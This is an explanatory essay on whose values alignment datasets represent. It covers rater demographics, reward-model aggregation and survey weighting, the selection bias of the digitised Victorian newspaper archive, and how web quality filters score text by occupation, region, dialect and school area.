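# Whose values alignment datasets represent: socioeconomic and demographic coverage of value data

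## What value data is and what it means for it to represent people

Value data is any record from which the developers of AI systems infer what people care about or judge to be right. It includes text that people wrote for other reasons, answers to surveys and rating tasks, and records of what people did. Companies use it to train language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), and researchers use it to check whose opinions a finished model most closely matches. No such record covers everyone. People who write a lot, read English and sign up for paid online studies are much easier to reach than people who don't, and which group a person falls into depends a good deal on income, schooling and literacy.

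*CoVal*, an OpenAI study (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), illustrates this difficulty. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each of them up to 20 questions that a chatbot user might ask, such as "would universal basic income help the us economy?" Participants ranked four possible answers to each question. They then scored a list of criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could add their own. On basic income, participants overall favoured data from real pilot schemes and arguments on both sides, and marked down any hint that poorer people are lazy.

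A person's own income might well affect their view of basic income, so it matters who the participants were. They had chosen to take part, and they had to be able to read English. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an earlier account of the same study, lists the English requirement as a source of selection bias. For example, a Kenyan farm worker who reads only Swahili could not have joined, even though Kenya was one of the 19 countries.

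An invented example with a wide gap between two groups makes it easier to see where a group's views can drop out on the way into a model. In this example, half of the population has no university degree and prefers answer A to answer B 70% of the time. Graduates, the other half, prefer A 30% of the time, so the whole population prefers A exactly 50% of the time. Real gaps can be far smaller. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters judged which of two actions was preferable in a range of scenarios, and their leanings were much the same in every recorded demographic group.

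### The route into a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word from an enormous body of web pages, digitised books and computer code. The people who contribute at this stage are the writers of that text, most of them unknowingly. Many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, say is not a random sample even of the web. An active minority of users writes most of what is online, and people from rich, educated, Western societies are overrepresented in that minority. Developers then apply a quality filter, a rule or classifier that decides which pages stay, so whoever defined good writing for the filter also affects whose writing is included.

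The next kind of data is example answers, each pairing an instruction with a good response. The contributors are fewer and usually closer to the developer. They are contractors and volunteers who write responses by hand, or researchers who use templates to turn existing tests into instructions. Increasingly, another model writes the examples. Stanford University trained Alpaca on instructions it had generated with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that had itself been trained on examples of this kind, so Alpaca's responses presumably reflect the tastes of the people behind those earlier examples.

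After that, developers collect preference data, which consists of choices between alternative answers or scores for them. The standard way to use this data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, raters rank several answers by some criterion, such as how harmful they are. Second, if more than one person rated the same answers, developers merge the rankings, for example by majority vote. Third, they use the merged rankings to train a reward model, which can score any answer. Fourth, they adjust the language model until it tends to produce answers that score well. Raters contribute only the rankings, while developers choose the criterion, the merging method and the raters. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of the public documents on six families of models, reports that the early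 rater pools it traced had 30 to 40 people.

To get from choices to scores, a reward model needs a rule. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives each answer a single number, its reward r. The probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives it about 73%, and a negative gap makes B the more likely choice. If a share p of the choices goes to A, the fitted gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). The formula has no term for who made each choice. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the model treats all evaluators equally, which means that a group counts for exactly as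 much as its share of the comparisons.

Developers can also replace most of the raters with an AI judge. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and the AI marks answers against it. The values that enter the data are then those of the people who write the list. Anthropic's first list, from 2022, borrowed from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights among other documents. Ziems and colleagues object that such sources reason in terms of individual rights, which other ethical traditions may not do. Chalkidis quotes Anthropic's defence that all 193 UN member states have ratified the declaration at least in part. Members of the public can also contribute principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gathered them through Polis, an online platform for deliberation, and trained a model on the result.

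To compare participants' judgments with its existing rulebook, the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same four answers by the rulebook. Participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. But OpenAI had previously trained the model on human preference data, and it warns that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. The 80% figure therefore probably also reflects the preferences of earlier contributors. Such contributors are becoming harder for outsiders to trace. Chalkidis found that developers published a fair amount about their raters in 2022 and 2023 but very little since, while model-written data had become most of what some of them train on.

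Saying that a dataset represents people can mean at least three things: that the sample includes the right people, that their views are still present after being merged, or that the finished model behaves in line with those views. A dataset can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### The right people in the sample

Whether a dataset includes the right people depends on its target population, the people whose values it should represent, and someone has to choose that population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveys Americans who use AI assistants rather than all adults, because use of these tools rises steeply with education and falls with age. That choice is sensible for a study of consumers. A developer who made the same choice for value data would be deliberately giving less-educated people a smaller voice, even if the sample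 represented AI users perfectly.

Coyne argues that whether a rating task needs a cross-section of the public depends on the raters' role. If they are extending the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, the best raters are those who think like the designers. If they are supplying evidence on a matter of fact, expertise counts, and it may be right to exclude people who lack it. If the aim is to find out what a community thinks, a representative pool is one good way to do so, though well-informed observers of that community could also do the job. A representative pool is essential only when raters have authority, like a small legislature whose decisions bind the developer because of whom its members represent.

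*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes instructions that fix a single meaning for a word like "helpful" from instructions that let raters supply their own. Under detailed guidelines, disagreement counts as error, and a rater's background ought to matter less. The basic-income question was of the second kind, since OpenAI asked participants for their own preferences.

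Once the target population is settled, a dataset can miss people in it in two ways. Coverage error arises when some of them had no chance of entering the data, like the Swahili reader. Nonresponse occurs when people who were selected don't take part or don't answer. The two are hard to separate in studies that rely on volunteers, because nobody drew a sample, and having many volunteers doesn't solve the problem. OpenAssistant, a crowdsourcing project that collected conversations and ratings for training chatbots, attracted more than 13,000 volunteers working in 35 languages. Ziems and colleagues report that 89.1% of them identified as male and that their median age was 26.

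In the example of answers A and B, a developer recruits 1,000 raters online and gets 100 non-graduates and 900 graduates. 70 of the non-graduates and 270 of the graduates prefer A, which is 34% of all raters. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.34 / 0.66), about −0.66. The reward model now scores B clearly above A, and training will push the chatbot towards B, although the population is evenly split. Recruiting 100,000 people from the same source would only give a more precise estimate of the same 34%. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the underlying result that the average of the raters' choices is an unbiased estimate of a population's preference when the raters are drawn at random from that population. Adding raters then reduces the random error, but it doesn't correct a bias in who gets drawn.

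The standard correction is weighting, which counts under-sampled groups more heavily so that the sample matches known population shares. Non-graduates are 50% of the population and 10% of the sample, so each one counts as 5 people. Each graduate counts as 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted number preferring A is 70 × 5 + 270 × 0.56, or 500 out of 1,000. This returns the estimate to 50% and the reward gap to 0.

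This weighting makes the estimate less precise. Half of the total weight now rests on 100 people, so the result would move a lot if a handful of them had answered differently. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a rule of thumb for estimating the loss of precision, in which the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000² / (100 × 5² + 900 × 0.56²), or about 360. The developer paid for 1,000 raters but has roughly the precision of 360 drawn at random, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points instead of 3.

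Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried this kind of repair on real preference data in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They took PRISM, a public dataset that records who its raters are, and tried to match US adults on seven attributes, including education and employment. In one version, they drew a panel of 145 raters in roughly the right proportions and discarded the rest. In the other, they kept all the raters and weighted each by their chance of landing on such a panel. They then judged the trained models against 75 principles that a representative American panel had produced. The models trained on the panel ranked first, followed by those trained with weighting and then those trained with no correction.

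That is encouraging, with two reservations. The weights reproduce the average over all the panels the lottery could have drawn, so the lead of the one panel they drew may be partly luck. They also did not restrict the pool by country, so although the panel had the right proportion of graduates for the United States, some of the people filling the American quotas lived in other countries.

The same worry applies to any weighting scheme, because weighting assumes that the members of a group who took part would answer like the members who didn't. Non-graduates who join online studies may be more at home on the internet than other non-graduates, and perhaps closer to graduates in outlook. Suppose that the 100 non-graduates in the sample therefore prefer A only 50% of the time. The weighted count is then 50 × 5 + 270 × 0.56, or about 400, and the estimate is 40%. The weighted sample matches the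 population exactly on education, but the estimate is still ten points off, and nobody could detect the error from the sample alone. *CBDC Stress Test in a Dual-Currency Setting* (2025), a paper on digital currencies with an annex on survey samples, states that weights cannot correct for characteristics that nobody measured or for groups that are almost absent. For example, weighting cannot recover the opinions of elderly rural people if none of them answered the survey.

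### Views that survive the merging

If the developer had a perfect sample, 50% would prefer A, the reward gap would be 0, and the reward model would rate the two answers as equally good. That describes neither group, because each has a clear favourite. Separate models fitted to each group would have a gap of about +0.85 for non-graduates and about −0.85 for graduates.

*MiCRo* (2025) proposes to model the population as a mixture instead, with one reward function per group. The overall probability of choosing A is then the average of the groups' Bradley–Terry probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the population. For two equal groups with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, this is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3, which is still 50%, but the model keeps each group's preferences separate. These groups are hard to identify when nobody recorded who chose what. A population split into two opposing groups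 and a population of undecided people choosing at random both produce a 50% split, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a proof that choices between pairs of answers cannot by themselves distinguish such cases. Rankings of three or more answers can help, as can keeping each rater's identity in the data, but *Whose Gold?* (2026) searched for datasets with several raters per item and found few that keep rater identities.

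When the groups are unequal in size, the merged model leans towards the larger one. *PAFO* (2026) counters this tendency in reward models with further training on the smaller group's data. Predicting each rater separately does not reliably solve the problem. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that such predictions are more accurate for people who agree with the other raters, and found no significant benefit from having more of a person's own ratings. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that unpopular opinions can be lost even when ratings are not averaged.

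OpenAI's study provides an example of merging actual opinions. Its full dataset keeps an average of 15 criteria per question, including ones that conflict. A condensed version keeps up to four that score highly and don't contradict each other, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool." In a follow-up test, scores computed from the criteria matched the crowd's combined ordering of two answers about 75% of the time. They matched individual raters' orderings a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

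How much this matters depends on how the data is used. *Whose Gold?* compared crowdworkers with experts and found that they often disagreed about which of two answers was better, yet produced identical rankings of six models. It calculates that with ten models, the same amount of disagreement would very probably have changed the order. A chatbot also needs some default answer, and being outvoted on it is not in itself unjust. Coyne points out that people have more reason to accept majority rule when there are many votes on different issues, because everyone wins sometimes. This argument is weaker for a group that makes up little of the sample and disagrees with the rest on many issues.

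### A model that behaves accordingly

Even when value data is good and carefully merged, a model may not follow it fully. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules. Anthropic's models did best, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84% on Anthropic's constitution, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. If models depart that often from principles their developers wrote down and trained for, they will not perfectly reflect even an accurate record of public opinion.

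It is also not obvious how a faithful model would behave. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three aims in the literature. A model might set out the range of views people hold, adopt a particular view on request, or give each answer as often as the population would. On the invented question, it could present the case for both A and B, favour A when a user asks for the typical non-graduate's view, or choose A half the time.

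A test of one aim can miss a failure in another. Suppose a model reverses the two groups' answers, picking A 30% of the time when speaking for non-graduates and 70% when speaking for graduates. Its overall figure of 50% matches the population exactly, but it is wrong about each group by 40 points. Wu and Bodhwani construct a similar case, with shares of 80% and 20%, as a mathematical possibility, not an observed result. This possibility is a reason to distrust any claim of representativeness based only on a population average.

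Even if a model represented every group's preferences accurately, someone would still have to decide what a chatbot should do about them. OpenAI turned its participants' rankings into proposed changes to the Model Spec. Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing the participants' preferences against other concerns, such as whether looser rules might permit mass manipulation. The company adopted some proposals, deferred others and decided against the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

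## Digitised Victorian newspapers and what the written record leaves out

Researchers who study the values of earlier centuries can't ask people what they meant, the way OpenAI could have asked its participants. They also have no survey answers from the time, because large-scale surveys began only in the 1970s, as *Using portraits to quantify the changes of generalized social trust* notes. So they look for values in what people left behind, such as paintings, plays and newspapers.

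A common method for studying text is to count words. Nicolas Baumard, a psychologist at the Université PSL in Paris, and his team counted terms such as "love", "lovesick" and "star-crossed" in summaries of literary works spanning 3,800 years. Science News' *AI can measure our cultural history. But is it accurate?* reports that the results supported an old idea that economic growth led to more love stories. Baumard's explanation is that affluence let people think about more than survival. *How to Develop Reliable Instruments to Measure the Cultural Evolution of Preferences* describes a similar study of plays, in which prosocial values, such as cooperation, became more prominent before the English and French revolutions, and living standards predicted the rise.

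These conclusions about people come from counting words in texts. *Reproductive Strategies and Romantic Love in Early Modern Europe*, which analyses 847 plays from 1550 to 1800, openly assumes that if affection matters in fiction, it matters to the audience too. Modern readers who like romantic fiction are also more likely to be in a relationship or to want one, which gives the assumption some support. That is reasonable evidence about audiences, but not about a farm labourer who never saw a play. Baumard accepts that "what we are studying is a fraction of humanity," because only some people could pay for books or spend time admiring paintings.

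In the Scientific American interview *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*, the social psychologist Michael Varnum explains why so few people in the past left writing that we can still read. For most of history nobody could write. Once writing existed, few people learned it, and fewer still wrote anything that survives. What survives comes disproportionately from the elite and the educated. This is an extreme coverage error, and researchers can no longer recruit the missing people.

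### Comparing the archive with what publishers printed

Choosing which printed texts to scan can leave out more people. The effect is measurable if a list of everything printed survives, and a nearly complete list survives for Victorian newspapers.

The family-history company Findmypast runs the British Newspaper Archive, an online collection of newspapers from the British Library. The archive holds over 92 million pages, or about 150 billion words, but this is under 20% of the Library's newspapers. In *Whose news?*, Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) used a method they call the Environmental Scan to compare the press as a whole with the archive as it stood in 2021, when it had about 1,600 titles from 1780 to 1920.

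They started from *Mitchell's Newspaper Press Directory*, a reference book for publishers and advertisers, first published in 1846 and annually from 1856. Its entries give details that library catalogues usually lack, including a paper's price and declared politics. For example, the *Brackley Observer* cost 1½d and called itself Liberal, while the *Altrincham and Bowdon Guardian* cost 2d or 3d and took "no part in politics".

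The team turned scans of the directories into a table and corrected a selection of editions by hand. They then matched the digitised newspapers to their directory entries, which gave each matched title a price and a political label. Publishers had described their politics in about 120 ways, which the team reduced to Conservative, Liberal, Radical, Independent, Neutral, "other" and no label. Independent papers belonged to no party, and Neutral ones tended to avoid politics altogether. Because the directories also list papers that nobody has scanned, the team could estimate the whole population of titles in a given year and compare the digitised titles with it.

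Beelen and colleagues look for three kinds of bias. Bias as missingness is the gap between what publishers printed and what has been digitised. Bias as divergence is the difference between the mix of newspapers in the archive and the mix in a representative archive. Bias as partisanship is the political slant of the text.

They estimate that the archive had around 20% of the titles ever printed. (This is separate from its share of the British Library's holdings, although the two figures are close.) The proportion fell almost continuously from about 1860, because the number of new titles rose sharply in the 1860s and 1870s and the digitised sample doesn't reflect that increase. London papers are less likely to be in the archive than provincial ones. These figures count titles, not issues, because the directories don't say how many issues each paper published.

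### Three ideas of a representative archive

To put a number on divergence, the team used a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares two sets of shares, p and q, through their average m:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = ½(pᵢ + qᵢ)

Here p holds the share of each political label in the archive, and q holds the shares it ought to have. The result is 0 if the two match exactly and 1 if they have no label in common. If the ideal were an even split, an archive that was 10% Liberal and 90% Conservative would score about 0.15.

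The awkward part is choosing q. Under proportional representation, q is simply the mix in the directories. That sounds fair, but the press had strong commercial reasons to reflect the outlook of people with property, and few papers were for working-class readers, who made up most of the population. A proportional archive keeps that imbalance. Equal representation gives every main label the same share, which can hugely inflate a tiny group and may be impossible if too few of its papers survive. Reweighted representation is a compromise. If a label has c titles out of N, its new score is

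c / (N + k × c)

and the scores are then rescaled to add up to 100%. The researcher chooses k. Setting it to 0 gives proportional representation, and a very large k gives something close to equal representation.

Take an invented press of 1,000 titles, with k set to 5:

| Label | Titles | Proportional | Reweighted | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 580 | 58% | 49.5% | 33.3% |
| Conservative | 400 | 40% | 44.4% | 33.3% |
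| Radical | 20 | 2% | 6.1% | 33.3% |

If an archive scans every Liberal and Conservative paper but none of the 20 Radical ones, its divergence is only 0.01 by the proportional standard, compared with 0.03 by the reweighted standard and 0.20 by the equal one. Someone who saw only the proportional score would think the archive nearly perfect and would not learn that the Radical papers were missing.

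The two standards similarly give different results for the real archive. By the proportional standard, Beelen and colleagues found no overall bias against Radical papers, in which they include Labour and socialist titles. By the reweighted standard, these papers are under-represented. The gap narrowed between the 1850s and the 1870s and then widened again, just as the press was expanding, though the numbers are small enough that the trend could be partly noise. These papers matter out of proportion to their number because they claimed to speak for the working classes.

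Among the larger groups, the archive over-represents papers aligned with a political party. The Liberal share is about 10 percentage points higher than in the directories for almost the whole period, and the Conservative share is also too high, but by less. Neutral papers are under-represented in the third quarter of the century and Independent papers in the fourth, generally by around 5 points. This considerably distorts the picture of the Victorian press, in which Independent and Neutral papers together made up a third of all titles from 1860 and were the largest group by the 1890s.

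The team also sorted the titles by when they were scanned, to see where the bias came from. Early projects served academics and set out to cover "serious" newspapers with long runs from different regions, which tended to be party papers. After about a third of the titles had been scanned, the focus shifted to people researching local and family history, and the archive added many more Neutral papers. Unlike in the invented survey of graduates and non-graduates, adding data reduced the overall political bias, because the selection changed. But the early collections still circulate as separate datasets, so a researcher who uses one of them gets the older, stronger bias.

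### Why the mix of papers affects the values

The political mix would matter much less if all newspapers had written about the same things in the same way. To test whether they did, the team used a partisanship measure that compares each word's frequency in, for example, Liberal papers with its frequency in other papers from the same year. They repeated the comparison on random tenths of the data, then divided the average difference by one plus its variance, so that words with a large and consistent difference ranked highest.

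As expected, bishops and rectors appear more in Conservative papers, and Baptists and Methodists in Liberal ones. The words for social groups are more revealing, with "gentry", "earl" and "bart" (short for baronet) typical of Conservative papers and "people", "joiner" and "miners" typical of Liberal ones. Among words about morals, "temperance", "liquor" and "evils" are typical of Liberal papers, and "desirable", "pleasure" and "regret" of Conservative ones. So a researcher who counted "temperance" to track Victorian concern about drink could get a higher figure simply because the archive has too many Liberal papers. The method would not pick out a word such as "freedom" if both sides used it equally often but meant different things by it.

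Price is a more direct clue to readers' class than politics, but still a rough one, since plenty of well-off people must have bought penny papers too. Beelen and colleagues don't compare the prices of digitised and undigitised titles, so their study can't show whether cheap papers were less likely to be scanned. It does show that the cheap papers in the archive are harder for a computer to read. Of the words most typical of papers costing a penny or less, 38% were probably scanning errors, like "yeeterday" for "yesterday". For more expensive papers, it was under 1%. Probable errors also made up 42.5% of the words most typical of Liberal papers and 1.5% of those most typical of Conservative ones. These figures cover only the words that set each group of papers apart, so they don't measure how much of the text is garbled. Poor paper and ink may be the cause of the errors, but the team hasn't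 established that.

A search for "yesterday" won't find "yeeterday", so searches and word counts lean towards more expensive and more Conservative papers even when the cheap ones are in the archive. Training a language model on the text probably has a similar effect. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931, including newspapers. In its experiments, training on text from conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The experiments didn't separate cheap papers from expensive ones, but if cheap papers scan worse, a model presumably learns less from each page of them.

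### Limits of the directories and of newspapers

The comparison is limited by errors and omissions in the directories. Publishers sometimes exaggerated how far their paper reached or how long it had existed. One London paper, the *Morning Advertiser*, gave five different political descriptions within a few years. Mitchell's also used a narrow definition of a newspaper, which excluded several suffragette publications that the British Newspaper Archive now includes. If the directories omit a group, the scan can't detect that the group is missing from the archive. Titles with little more than a name in the directories were also less likely to be digitised, and so little is known about them that it is hard to judge what was lost.

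Counting titles gives a national daily the same weight as a small-town weekly. The team couldn't weight papers by readership because good circulation figures don't exist after the 1850s.

Even a complete newspaper archive would record only what owners, editors and advertisers chose to print. Reweighting can't recover what they left out, just as weighting a survey can't restore a group that never answered it. In the formula above, a group with no titles has c = 0, so its share is 0 for any value of k. Beelen and colleagues present the Environmental Scan as a way to understand bias in a collection, not to correct it, and they object to studies that use newspaper text to measure the happiness or morality of whole societies.

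The "validity ladder" in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (Poibeau, 2026) separates claims about texts, discourse and populations. For the newspapers, a claim about texts would be that "temperance" is more common in the archive's Liberal papers. A claim about discourse would be that the Liberal press treated drink as a moral problem, and a claim about a population would be that Liberal voters disapproved of drink. The Environmental Scan shows which papers are missing from the archive, which helps a lot in judging whether a pattern found there holds for the press as a whole, but it gives almost no help in inferring what voters thought.

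People who ask a chatbot what the Victorians thought are asking for the third kind of claim. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can write like a particular sort of person from 1831 to 1930, using 866 questions based on 187 texts. On the hardest tasks, such as writing a passage a given periodical might have printed, the best model scored about 72, on a scale where genuine passages average 90. Models tended to exaggerate whatever now seems old-fashioned, for instance by making female characters too pious. Even a perfect score would show only that a model could pass for a published writer, and Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that published writing is grounded "disproportionately in elite experience".

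### What other records can add

Varnum suggests two partial remedies. One is to adjust a historical model's answers using what psychologists know about social class today. This assumes that class shaped people's views in 1850 much as it does now, which seems doubtful. The other is to check the answers against different kinds of historical records, such as the archives of marriages, divorces and crimes that researchers already use. These can include people who never published anything.

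To widen their written sources, Underwood and colleagues searched for books by women, included the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and added trial records and English-language books published in cities such as Bombay and Madras. One of their questions is how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A colonial government report of 1882 describes Macaulay's advocacy as decisive. Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, points out that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay intervened. A collection with only the government report would have included just one side of the dispute over who deserved the credit. But Basu was also a physician, so including his work broadens the range of nationalities and political views much more than the range of classes.

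Historical data can also cover societies that left no writing, but someone has to interpret the evidence. A now-retracted study in *Nature* used data on more than 400 societies from the past 10,000 years to test whether belief in gods who punish bad behaviour came before or after large, complex societies. Edward Slingerland, a specialist in Chinese philosophy and comparative religion, complained to Science News that most of the people coding the data were research assistants who didn't know the history of religion, and that they sometimes chose arbitrarily between competing theories.

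Court records can include the words of people who couldn't write, because somebody else took them down. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) included proceedings from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, as a source of legal and spoken language. A witness explaining why a neighbour's conduct seemed wrong might reveal a moral judgement that no newspaper would have printed. But the witness was answering a lawyer's questions in a criminal case, perhaps with someone's freedom at stake, so the testimony is hardly a free statement of values.

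The training data also contains very little testimony. The Old Bailey supplied 39 million of the corpus's 54 billion tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes), or 0.07%. Parliamentary debates supplied about five times as much, and books from Harvard's library made up 97.68%. Luo and colleagues didn't study how changing these proportions would affect the model, so we don't know whether a larger share of testimony would change the values in the model's output.

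## Web text and the filters that select it

Most of the text that trains today's chatbots comes from the web, where publishing is cheap and requires no editor's approval. Web text should therefore include many of the people whom Victorian newspapers left out. But it still leaves many people out, because most write little or nothing online, and developers then discard much of what the others wrote.

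### Who writes the web

Developers rarely know who wrote the pages they use. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali web text for training models, lists the demographics of the people who wrote the text as unknown and "not recoverable".

Researchers know more about a few large sites. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence on the sources that developers most often treat as good writing. Wikipedia's editors are mostly men and seldom come from rural areas, and a small number of them write most of the content. For GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. In OpenWebText, an open copy of that dataset, 1% of the web domains supply 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the Guardian supply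 the most. Low pay also limits who can afford to become a journalist.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million English-language websites that had an "about" page. About three quarters belonged to organisations. Among the 2.6 million that belonged to individuals, jobs in the arts, design and media were the most common. Across all the sites, the United States was the most common country. This is a much wider group than Wikipedia's editors, but it still includes only people who have a website and describe themselves on it.

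### How a filter scores a page

Raw web data is full of repeated privacy policies, stray computer code and pornography, so developers filter it. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method. A developer picks a small reference set of text that seems good, such as Wikipedia articles, and an equal amount of ordinary web text. The developer then trains a classifier to tell the two apart, uses it to score every page in the crawl between 0 and 1, and keeps the top-scoring fraction.

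For a perfect classifier, the score of a page x would be

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of finding that text in the reference set and p_web(x) is the probability of finding it in the ordinary crawl. A page that is three times as probable in the reference set scores 0.75, and one that is three times as probable in the crawl scores 0.25. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, usefulness or good sense. A page can also lose points simply because lots of people write like that online.

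OpenAI used a filter of this kind for GPT-3, released in 2020. The reference set was Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, and the classifier scored pages by their words and short word sequences. Pages with higher scores were more likely to be selected, but a low score didn't rule a page out.

### Scoring school newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues were the first to directly measure whose writing this filter favours. They rebuilt it from OpenAI's description, and their version correctly sorted 91.7% of a test set into reference text and ordinary web text. They then needed writing by people whose circumstances they could look up, so they chose American high school newspapers, which are roughly the same kind of publication and have known locations. They collected 910,000 articles, published between 2010 and 2019, from 1,410 schools that used one popular website template.

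The team averaged the scores for each school and matched 968 of the schools to data on the school and its area. They then ran a regression, which estimates how much the score changes with one feature when the others stay the same. These are the features with a statistically significant effect:

| Difference between schools | Change in average score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
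| All local adults have a degree instead of none | +5.9 |
| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private school | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. The regression predicts a gap of about 12.6 points between a school in an entirely urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000, and a school in an entirely rural county, where 15% have degrees and the median home costs $100,000. The rural setting accounts for 6.9 of those points, home values for 3.0 and education for 2.7.

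All the features together, including how rich, educated and urban a school's area is, explain only 14% of the variation in scores between schools, so they are a poor guide to any one school's score. The features also describe areas rather than authors, so a cleaner's daughter at a school in a rich suburb counts as coming from a rich area. Schools without a working website aren't in the data, though the team suspects that including them would extend the same trend.

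Subject matter had larger effects. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The pronoun effect matters for value data whoever the author is, because people often explain what they care about by describing their own lives.

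The filter agreed little with three other standards of quality, which the team used to test whether it favoured richer schools' newspapers because they were better written. The team had expected well-funded schools to publish more professional writing. But the filter gave similar scores to articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sites. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the essay question affected the scores far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored very high, while essays on whether to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience, scored low. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than fiction and non-fiction, and lower even than a collection of amateur novels. Examiners and prize juries have biases too, but the low agreement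 with all three standards makes the filter hard to defend as a measure of general quality.

### Which occupations and regions lose pages

Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters on their 10.3 million websites. Six were quality filters, including a version of GPT-3's, and four were meant to identify English. The team used a language model to extract the roles that people claimed on their "about" pages, such as "teacher" or "mother", and scored another page from each site with the filters. They then looked at two extreme cutoffs, one that removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and one that kept only the highest-scoring 10%.

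If a filter ignored occupation, removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages would remove about 10% of each group's pages, and keeping only the top 10% would keep about 10% of them. The GPT-3 version removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents' at the first threshold, and kept 38% of news correspondents' pages and 37% of game developers' at the second. A filter with only Wikipedia as its reference removed 20% of pages by dental assistants and by women who called themselves "momma" at the first threshold, and kept 33% of pages by sopranos at the second.

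Class explains only part of this. Five of the quality filters gave lower scores to pages from less prestigious occupations, but the relationship was small. Estate agents aren't usually poor, and their pages probably score badly because property listings look nothing like an encyclopedia. Topic generally had more influence than region or type of author. Organisations' pages also did worse than individuals', although the team had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing. One set of rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'.

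The English filters had a clearer regional bias. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages were in two languages, and others were in English but contained local names that the filter mistook for another language. A country's scores had no significant relationship with its GDP, so the filters seem biased against places where English appears alongside other languages rather than against poor countries as such.

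### African American Language in open corpora

Even a complete record of where authors live would not capture differences in how they write. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) compared African American Language (AAL) with White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia. AAL is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. For example, "he running" is standard AAL for "he is running". Many African Americans speak AAL, but not all do, and some other people speak it too.

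One study ran a classifier over 12 open training corpora to find documents that were most probably in African American Language (AAL). RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, had the highest share, at 0.18%. Google's widely used C4 had 0.07%, and the original RedPajama had 0.007%. FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages, had the lowest share, at 0.0009%, or about nine documents in a million.

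Those figures are far below the proportion of AAL speakers in the United States, but the comparison is rough because many AAL speakers write mainstream English online and much of the English web isn't American. The classifier, which was trained on tweets, also makes many mistakes. Three native AAL speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts and found AAL features in fewer than half of those in every band of classifier confidence. In the most confident band, they found them in 23%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The true share of AAL could therefore be even lower, unless the classifier also missed a lot of it.

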